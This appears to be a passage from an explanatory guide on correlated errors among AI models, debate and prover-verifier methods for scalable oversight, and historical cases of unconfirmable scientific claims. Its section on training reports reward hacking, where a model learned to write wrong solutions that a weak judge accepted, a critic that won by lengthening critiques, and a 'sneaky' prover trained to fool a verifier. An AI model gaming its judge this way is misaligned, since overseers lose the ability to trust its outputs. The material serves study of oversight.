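- **Tempting questions.** Every model is right on two questions in three. On the rest, each model is wrong 60% of the time, independently.

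In both cases each model is right 80% of the time, and when one is wrong, the other is wrong too 60% of the time. Someone who tested only pairs of models could not tell the two cases apart, or distinguish either from the 86% example above. But a majority vote gives very different results:

| Number of models | Independent errors | Trap questions | Tempting questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
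| 3 | 90% | 86% | 78% |
| 11 | 99% | 89% | 75% |
| Very many | 100% | 89% | 67% |

When some questions are traps that every model gets wrong, adding models helps correct occasional slips on the other questions, but the vote's accuracy can never exceed 89%. With tempting questions, adding models makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

Even a unanimous panel may be less reliable than it looks. When some questions are traps, eleven models all give the right answer to only 31% of the ordinary questions, because at least one usually makes a mistake, but they all agree on the wrong answer to every trap. A unanimous answer from eleven models is therefore right only 72% of the time, compared with 86% when two models agree.

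### How often do AI models share mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had erred at random. In the other, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options. There, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

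This 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the 60% in the calculation above was how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Both matter when a question has several possible answers. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If the second model is wrong 60% of the time when the first is, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the figure falls to 91%.

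Models from the same company shared more errors with one another, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Kim and colleagues found one pair, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public link between the two models. Shared errors also distort audits in which one model marks another's answers. The marking model usually overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

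Studies of particular subjects have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A user would need checked answers to know which model that was. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always match it. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. If the models were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would have to be wrong 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors.

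Correlated errors also limit what a user can gain by averaging forecasts. If n forecasts have the same error variance and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the average forecast has (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the error variance of a single forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o and of models from the Claude and Gemini families had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three forecasts removes 15% of the variance, and averaging any number cannot remove more than 23%. Human forecasters typically have error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2, averaging three forecasts removes 53%.

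### Why do separately built systems fail together?

AI companies train their models on much of the same text, which explains some of the shared errors. But systems built by separate developers can fail on the same cases even if they share no data, because some cases are harder than others.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that independently written programs can fail on the same inputs. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem, and ran the programs on a million test cases. Each program was very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 cases at least two failed together, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they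 failed independently. On two cases, eight failed at once. Some programmers had made different mistakes that showed up on the same difficult inputs, such as unusual arrangements of points.

Similarly, two models trained on different data might both underestimate corrosion in a narrow crevice of the engineering firm's anchorage, because crevice corrosion is hard to predict.

### Asking one model many times

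Users can also ask the same model a question several times and take the most common answer, a method researchers call self-consistency. It often improves accuracy because it removes occasional mistakes. Many systems also treat the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence.

Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 answers. To collect them, 53 participants in a graduate course asked models each question 50 times. In 77% of the results for a set of difficult four-option science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

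Some of this agreement had little to do with the science. When Ding reordered the options for 48 of the questions, the smaller model's most common answer had the same content as before only 35% of the time. The model avoided option D regardless of its content. Some of the apparent errors may also have come from faulty answer keys.

GPT-4.1 was already outdated when Ding published the study in July 2026. Newer models answer far more questions of this kind correctly, so the 48% figure does not apply to them. The study also left out models trained to reason at length, except in a small test of newer Claude models. In that test, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong in 36% of the cases where it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time.

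More consistent answers were still more likely to be right in all twelve combinations of model, instructions and question set. Ding found that a system that stopped repeating a question once the answers settled needed 60% fewer samples, without making more errors. A model is probably unsure if it keeps changing its answer, but it may also give the same wrong answer every time.

### Looking for independent errors

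Getting a second opinion from another company's model may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged the quality of other models' answers, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose past errors were similar. This requires some checked cases, and no single fixed rule it tested worked best everywhere.

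Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict shared failures from ordinary text. They took the responses of two models to the same open-ended prompt and compressed them, as one would compress a file, first separately and then joined together. If C is the compressed length, the distance between responses x and y is

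(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

If the responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately, and to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If the second response repeats many patterns from the first, the joined text might compress to 550 bytes, for a distance of 0.3. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the order of the bytes and measured again to remove the part of the distance that came only from which characters the models used.

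They did this for all 703 pairs among 38 models. Pairs that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of questions, after allowing for how accurate the models were and how similar their responses were in meaning. The relation was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Nobody has yet shown that a panel chosen by this method gives better answers.

Different evidence is usually more useful than a different model. If nobody entered the patient's trip to an outbreak area in her record, a second model that reads the same record will miss it too. The doctor could ask a model given only the brain scan. If the scan's findings are three times as likely with autoimmune encephalitis as with an infection, they raise the odds of autoimmune encephalitis from 7:3 to 21:3, a probability of about 88%. The two models could still both be wrong if the patient had a rare infection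 that looks like the autoimmune disease both in her symptoms and on the scan.

Using different methods can help in the same way. The number theorist could have one system compute more terms of her sequence and another look for a reason why no later term can be a square. A bug in the first system's program would not affect the second system's argument.

The second model should also answer before it sees the first model's answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under stated conditions, that a model is more likely to adopt another system's wrong answer when that answer resembles a mistake the model was already inclined to make. So if both models lean towards similar mistakes, seeing the first answer could lead the second model to settle on a wrong answer it might otherwise have avoided.

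### Checking the disagreements first

Disagreement can be more useful than agreement because it shows the user which answers to check. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each with 80% accuracy, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time. They disagree on 160 questions, and exactly one of them is wrong on each. A user who planned to follow the first model would find 80 of its 200 errors by checking its answers to those questions. Checking 160 of its answers at random would find about 32.

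The other 120 errors are among the 840 answers the models agree on, so the user should also check a random sample of those answers, as in an audit against an answer key.

### How does debate work?

When two models disagree, the user could ask them to argue it out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a formal version of this in 2018, which they called AI safety via debate. They intended it mainly as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. A typical debate works like this:

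1. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question.
2. They write their arguments over a fixed number of rounds and can read what the other wrote in earlier rounds.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the debate and picks a winner.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets a reward.

Making AI models argue could help if a false answer is harder to defend against a capable opponent than a true one. A judge may also have to check very little. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. A critic claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The change's author defends the function step by step, and the critic objects to a step that uses code from a shared library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library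 is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

If each round halves the part of the argument in dispute, ten rounds narrow an argument of 1,024 steps to a single step. Irving and his colleagues proved that, in principle, a judge with limited computing power could use debate to settle far harder problems than it could solve alone. Their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

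Debate is an awkward format for an honest adviser, because a model assigned the wrong answer has to argue for something it doesn't believe. A judge who knows this can treat both sides as advocates. Alternatively, one model can give its sincere answer and the other can sincerely criticize it, which would still help if the first had made an honest mistake.

### Does debate help the judge?

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which had to argue for the wrong answer half the time:

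| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% right | 78% right | 88% right |
| AI models | 48% right | 54% right | 76% right |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. However, the debaters helped partly because they could quote a text the judges had not seen. A user who can't check a conjecture usually lacks the ability to judge it, rather than access to a text.

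*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added questions in mathematics, coding, logic and science where nothing was hidden from the judge. On these, debate gave weaker AI judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate still beat a single adviser assigned an answer at random, but that is a low standard, since the adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser could choose which answer to defend, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. Someone hearing a sincere argument from a mistaken expert is in a similar position. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at spotting wrong choices, although slightly less likely to accept right ones.

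More recent results suggest that debate helps under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and a critic agreed or disagreed with it, so neither had to argue against its own view. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models and judges, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. These differences may explain when a critic helps, but five pairings are too few to be sure. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, so a single good critique may be enough.

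Debate has also helped people who started with false beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects, and arranged for about half to start with the wrong general idea. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share who chose the right answer from 41% to 58%. Questioning a single adviser that argued for either the right or the wrong answer did not help. Guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time, so few users would want to rely on one judgment that is right 58% of the time. Combining participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy to 65%.

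Discussion after the debate did not make the human judges more accurate. It sometimes made AI judges less accurate, because they tended to join the majority. In panels made up of copies of one model, lone judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than lone judges with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones. Seven judges were no more accurate than three, as one would expect if they often made the same errors.

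The assumption that truth has an advantage in argument may also hold less well for AI than for people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models that argued for false claims were as persuasive to unsure listeners as models that argued for true ones. Falsehoods did worse only with listeners who were already confident of the truth. The listeners heard only one side, so the result does not refute debate, but it shows why an opponent has to expose an error clearly enough for the judge to recognise it.

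### Training models to be easier to check

A model can learn to write arguments that are easier to judge, but it can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, just as the engineering firm's designs could exploit errors in its simulator.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. The researchers used the correct answers to measure the model's accuracy but never showed them to the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write solutions that the judge accepted even when they were wrong, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers instead.

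The later stages of training matter more than this small difference in the peak. Without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so it helps if accuracy doesn't fall afterwards. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words, which fixed the problem but left the critic less room to explain a complicated mistake.

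Another approach, prover-verifier training, aims for answers that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three roles in repeated rounds:

- a small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct;
- a "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted;
- a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

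Training against the sneaky prover exposed the verifier's weak points and made it harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's, so the method makes answers easier to check only when they come from a helpful model. This matters less if we assume the adviser is honest. The verifier also has to be trained on problems with known answers, and there may be none that resemble the user's question.

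Writing for a weak checker can make a model less accurate, an effect researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the original solution alone and training a second model to translate it into a form that is easier to check. The paper does not test whether people find the translations easier to check.

People also make mistakes when they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore counts separately how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a person wrongly fails a right answer in 5% of checks. Over 20 independent checks, a right answer would fail at least one 64% of the time, so a user who rejected every answer that failed a check would reject most of the right ones. The user would need to repeat failed checks or tolerate a few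 failures.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All these methods need someone to find the flaw in a wrong argument. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, in experiments where people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

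Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians can prove is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A debater could argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none from X up to the number itself. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent can't tell which without knowing something about the unknown factors. If the debater keeps splitting each range in two, the opponent still won't know where to object. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge, but they found less obvious ones for every physics question they studied.

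An honest adviser can produce the same problem by accident. Suppose a model gives an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A user who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. An honest critic might only be able to say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which would be equally true of a sound argument. The halving method also fails, because the critic doesn't know which half contains the error.

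Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose as a reply, removes the need to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks the main claim into smaller claims that together support it.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process for that claim until they reach something the judge can check.

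In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the two statements a probability of 50%. The prover can't tell which is false either, so it gains nothing by challenging either figure, and the probabilities are too low to support a conclusion that needs both statements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can defeat a prover that makes a false claim without needing much more computing power than the prover has.

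The drawback is that some sound arguments lose too. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to be right. If the estimator gives each step 99.9% instead of 100%, and treats the steps as independent, the probability of the conclusion falls from 100% to 37%. To win, the prover would have to show that 99.9% is too low, which may be impossible when the judge can't measure such small differences. A stable argument might instead have five independent lines of support, any one of which would be enough. If the estimator lowers the probability of each from 70% to 65%, the chance that all five fail rises only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

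The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. This was an honest mistake, which three of the authors later found and corrected.

Prover-estimator debate would therefore be a poor way to judge a 400-page proof in which every step is necessary. The number theorist would do better to have the proof written in Lean, which checks every step. This kind of debate suits the anchorage better, because the firm can ask for several separate reasons to believe that the alloy will last. But those reasons must not all depend on the same few months of saltwater tests, or they could all be wrong.

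## How has science treated sincere claims that others could not confirm?

Scientists faced sincere claims they could not confirm long before AI models began to make them. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no mathematician can personally verify every result they build on. They tend to rely instead on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. Six cases since 1913 show what happened when such trust could not settle a claim. The claimants all appear to have been sincere, but some were wrong, and two of the disputes are still unresolved.

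### Ramanujan's letters to Hardy (1913)

In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an accounts clerk in Madras. Ramanujan's early letters contained about 120 formulas, nearly all without proof. He had already written to two other Cambridge mathematicians, who did not help him.

Hardy recognised a few of the formulas as known results and proved others, some with much more effort than he expected. He could not prove some that involved continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions without end). He decided they had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to make them up. He also considered fraud, but rejected it because he thought great mathematicians were more common than frauds skilful enough to write such formulas.

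The formulas Hardy could prove gave him evidence about the ones he could not, though they were not a random sample. Ramanujan's reliability turned out to depend on the subject. He claimed to have a formula that gave the number of primes below any number with very little error. This was false, because his reasoning ignored the complex zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how the primes are spread out. Anyone who trusted him about primes because he was right about continued fractions would have been misled.

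Hardy and the universities helped Ramanujan before seeing proofs of his formulas. The University of Madras gave him a research scholarship in 1913, and in 1914 he moved to Cambridge, where Hardy pressed him for proofs. If the formulas had been worthless, the universities would have lost a modest stipend and Hardy some of his time.

Other mathematicians later proved Ramanujan's continued fraction formulas. Even one of the false formulas was useful, because it led Hardy and Ramanujan to a method for estimating how many ways a whole number can be written as a sum of positive whole numbers. Bruce Berndt spent more than twenty years working through the roughly 3,000 results in Ramanujan's notebooks and found very few errors.

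### Cold fusion (1989)

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop glass cell. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The deuterium collected in a palladium electrode. They reported that the cell produced more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

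Pons and Fleischmann's fusion cell looked easy to build, and laboratories around the world tried it within weeks. Few had exact instructions, so a failure proved little. Supporters could reply that the palladium was the wrong kind or had absorbed too little deuterium. Physicists could also check the claim another way, because known fusion reactions that produced so much heat would have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby, and Pons and Fleischmann were unharmed. A few laboratories reported successes, but Georgia Tech withdrew its own within days, after finding that its neutron detector responded to heat.

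Utah put $5 million into cold fusion research, including an institute that closed in 1991. A US Department of Energy panel reported in November 1989 that the evidence was not persuasive. The panel advised against a special programme but supported modest funding for well-designed experiments through the usual channels. A second review in 2004 reached much the same conclusion.

In 2015 Google began funding a re-examination of cold fusion, which cost about $10 million and involved some 30 researchers at several laboratories. In 2019 they reported that they had found no sign of the effect. They could not rule it out entirely, because they had found it hard to load palladium with as much deuterium as supporters said was necessary. The project did produce better instruments for measuring heat. In 2025 a team led by Curtis Berlinguette, who had worked on the project, reported that loading palladium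 with deuterium electrochemically raised the rate of ordinary, beam-driven fusion by about 15%. Their device used vastly more energy than it released, so the result does not support the 1989 claim.

### The OPERA neutrinos (2011)

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The neutrinos came from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 kilometres away. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds before light would have, a lead of 18 metres.

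The collaboration had recorded about 16,000 neutrinos, so chance was not a plausible explanation. Its members had spent months looking for a mistake. They published the measurement without offering a theory to explain it and asked other physicists to scrutinise the result.

Outsiders could not inspect the cables, but they could compare the claim with other evidence. Neutrinos from a supernova had reached Earth in 1987, within hours of its light, after a journey of about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA had measured, they would have arrived four years earlier. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison was not decisive. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow then calculated that neutrinos moving faster than light would have lost much of their energy on the way to OPERA's detector, which had recorded no such loss.

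CERN sent a new beam in much shorter pulses, so that OPERA could time each neutrino individually. Twenty neutrinos arrived as early as before. This result ruled out one possible error, but both experiments used the same faulty timing system. In February 2012 the collaboration reported that a badly connected optical fibre had made the neutrinos seem about 73 nanoseconds early. A clock that ran slightly fast had hidden part of the error. In March a separate detector at Gran Sasso, ICARUS, found that neutrinos travelled at the expected speed.

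OPERA's two leaders resigned that month after a vote of no confidence, although the motion had not passed. They lost their positions even though they had published an anomaly openly and their collaboration had found its own mistake within five months.

### Hales and the Kepler conjecture (1998)

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which his student Samuel Ferguson had helped him complete. It had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

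The journal *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof. They could follow the text but could not check every computer calculation. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify it.

The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006. By then Hales had started a project to verify every step with proof-checking programs. The project took more than twenty people eleven years and produced a complete formal proof in 2014. Along the way, Hales and his collaborators found errors in the published text, all of which they could correct. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the theorem alongside others that have formal proofs, such as Fermat's Last Theorem.

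The 99% certainty would have been enough for most practical decisions, and anyone who wanted to pack spheres efficiently could have relied on it in 2003. Mathematicians wanted more certainty for a theorem that others might build on for centuries, and at the time it took them a decade to get it. Such work has since become much faster. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude formalised a proof of that theorem in 11 days, a task that people had expected to take years.

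### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture (2012)

The abc conjecture concerns sums of whole numbers with no common factor, such as 3 + 125 = 128. The different primes that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. This product is usually larger than the sum, but here it is smaller. The conjecture is that large exceptions are rare: for any exponent above 1, the sum exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

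In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted about 600 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture. He had developed the underlying theory largely alone, and almost nobody else could follow it. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that someone who claims a proof has a duty to convince other mathematicians, and that they have no duty to work it out for themselves. Many still tried. Scientific American's *Biggest Mystery in Mathematics in Limbo after Cryptic Meeting* reported that a 2015 workshop in Oxford produced "a few clues but no firm answers".

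In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. Publication changed few minds. When a journal run by his own institute accepted the proof in 2020, some experts still said it had a fatal flaw, according to Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published*.

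In 2026 a group of mathematicians from Japan, the Netherlands and Canada announced Project LANA to check the theory in Lean. Their interim report in July reached no verdict. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) explains that many members still cannot see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. They do not know whether the proof has a gap or they have failed to understand it.

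Project LANA also disagrees with Scholze and Stix about what is wrong. They had pointed to an inconsistency between several ways of comparing quantities in the theory. The project accepts that the inconsistency exists but thinks Mochizuki's intended argument avoids it. The argument depends instead on another condition, which the project describes as "not manifestly false" but cannot prove. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, sees no reason to suspend judgment. He thinks the journal's refereeing failed and that it published a proof with a gap at the place Scholze and Stix had identified.

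Mochizuki has also turned to Lean. His *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) outlines the disputed step in code and presents formalisation as a way to communicate the argument as well as verify it. After fourteen years, the two sides at least agree on which step needs a proof.

### Google's chip-placement system (2021)

In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large blocks of a computer chip in under six hours. They said its layouts were as good as or better than those human experts took months to produce, and that Google had used it to design its own AI chips.

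Outsiders could check little of this because the chip designs were confidential and the code that Google released in 2022 was incomplete. Andrew Kahng, a specialist at the University of California, San Diego, had written a favourable commentary to accompany the paper. His team rebuilt the missing parts and in 2023 reported that commercial software and simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s, usually produced better layouts. Inside Google, a group led by Satrajit Chatterjee had come to similar conclusions. Google declined to publish them and later dismissed Chatterjee, who sued.

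Google replied that Kahng's team had not tested the published method, because they had skipped training the system on other chips first, used far less computing power and stopped training too early. *Nature* added a warning to Google's paper in 2023, investigated, and removed the warning in 2024, when it also published an addendum by Google's researchers. Critics continued to dispute the results.

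Google says it has used the system for several generations of chips. This is good evidence that the layouts work, but it does not show they are better than what other methods would have produced. To settle that, both sides would have to run their preferred methods on the same public designs, with the same computing budget and a measure of success chosen in advance.

### How often do published findings hold up?

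Famous cases are not a random sample of scientific claims. Since the 2010s, researchers have repeated large sets of published studies to estimate how many hold up. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published repeats of 100 psychology studies. In 2018, a second group published repeats of 21 social science experiments that had appeared in *Nature* and *Science*.

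The largest recent project is SCORE, which involved 865 researchers and sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results. SCORE teams tried to replicate findings from 164 papers using new data.

| Project | Studies or papers tested | Replicated | Average effect, compared with the original |
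|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration (2015) | 100 | 36% | 49% |
| *Nature* and *Science* experiments (2018) | 21 | 62% | about 50% |
| SCORE (2026) | 164 | 49% | 40% |

Here a finding counts as replicated if repeating the study produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction. When Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied thirteen criteria to SCORE's replications, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Laboratory biology has similar problems, with a Brazilian project that repeated 47 biomedical experiments reporting rates between 15% and 45% in 2025, depending on the criterion.

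A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, since a repeat can miss a real effect. Suppose replications detect 90% of real effects and wrongly confirm 2.5% of false ones. If 49% of replications succeeded, about 53% of the original findings would be real. Replications would find smaller effects on average even if every original finding were real, because journals prefer striking results, which chance has often exaggerated.

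Researchers can predict fairly well which findings will replicate. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents then suggests that the traders think the finding has about a 70% chance of replicating. An analysis published in 2021 pooled 103 findings from four replication projects. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that a finding will replicate, and a price below 50 cents as a prediction that it won't, the markets were correct for 73% of the findings. A simple survey of the same kind of experts was correct for 71%.

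SCORE's two human forecasting methods, a market and a structured group discussion, reached 78% and 76% on their best measures. If half of all findings replicate and forecasters are right 77% of the time in both directions, a favourable forecast raises the probability that a finding will replicate from 50% to 77%. The likelihood ratio is modest, about 3.3, but a forecast is much cheaper than a replication. Traders can also bet on thousands of findings while the organisers replicate a random sample and settle only those contracts, but the organisers cannot settle a contract on a claim that nobody can ever test.

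SCORE also tested three automated forecasting systems, and none was consistently effective. The programme began in 2019, so these results are little evidence about the AI models of late 2026. SCORE's other results suggest why prediction is hard for any forecaster. For example, whether other researchers could reproduce a finding from the original data was only weakly related to the project's other measures of credibility.

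### Which practices helped?

Shared materials made the clearest measurable difference. SCORE's teams tried to repeat the original analysis of 143 papers on the same data. They got exactly the published result for 77% of papers that shared both data and code, but for only 11% of papers whose data they had to reconstruct from public sources. Authors who share their work may be more careful, so sharing may not explain the whole gap. Sharing also makes failed replications easier to interpret. Cold fusion's supporters could blame almost any failure on a difference in materials, and Google could say that Kahng's team had tested a different method.

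Independent checks help most when they avoid the suspected source of error. OPERA confirmed its own false result when it repeated the measurement with the same timing system. ICARUS, using a separate detector, did not reproduce the result. Claimants can also ask for independent checks. In 2020 Scholze, who had doubts about a difficult proof of his own, asked specialists in Lean, a proof-checking program, whether they could check it. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that the program had confirmed the proof.

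Mathematicians can also use a result they cannot confirm by proving a conditional theorem, of the form "if A is true, then B is true". They have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function that Ramanujan overlooked. If the hypothesis is false, readers know which theorems they can no longer use, and if someone proves it, all of those theorems become unconditional. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that there are no zeros in part of the region where they might have existed, and the proof was checked in Lean. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that many other results became unconditional as a result.

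The same release contained a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. When Leech and colleagues wrote about it, the proof depended on two other new results from the release that nobody had confirmed. A careful author could still have used the proof by stating both results as assumptions. The number theorist could likewise state the conjecture about perfect squares as an assumption in every theorem of her new theory. She would still lose two years of work if the conjecture turned out to be false, but other people would not rely on her theorems by mistake.

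Provisional labels serve a similar purpose outside mathematics. OPERA called its result an anomaly, and *Nature* warned readers while it investigated the chip paper. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described three new sets of results as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Such a label is most useful when it identifies what nobody has checked and someone is responsible for updating it. Otherwise it can stay on a result for years, and readers will learn to ignore it.

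Funders can pursue unlikely claims on a limited budget without first agreeing whether they are true. Suppose practical cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion, and Google's $10 million project would have found it if it existed. By the rule p > L/(G + L), the project was worth funding if its chance of success was above about one in 100,000. That rule would justify testing many improbable claims, so a funder also needs to set a total budget and compare the claims. Utah committed its $5 million in the initial excitement and set up an institute before anyone had a reliable experiment for it to study.

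### What does it cost to dismiss a true claim?

Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, concluded in 1847 that doctors were carrying a deadly infection from autopsies to women in childbirth, so he had the doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime. Deaths among mothers in his clinic fell from 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) in 1846 to 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) in 1848. He could not explain this satisfactorily, since nobody yet had a germ theory of disease, and many doctors rejected his conclusion for years. In a clinic of that size with the old death rate, about 360 more mothers would have died for each year of delay.

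Other hospitals could have tried Semmelweis's method without accepting his explanation. Washing hands took so little effort that even a small chance he was right would have justified a trial. Doctors made the wrong decision because they asked whether he had proved his theory, which required much stronger evidence than starting to wash their hands did.

When mathematicians reject a correct proof, the result is usually lost time. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German radio engineer, published a solution to a problem dating back to Carl Friedrich Gauss, which asks which number systems of a certain kind have unique factorisation. His paper was hard to follow, and specialists thought it had a serious gap. Alan Baker and Harold Stark independently solved the problem in the 1960s. Stark then showed that the proof by Heegner, who had died in 1965, was essentially right.

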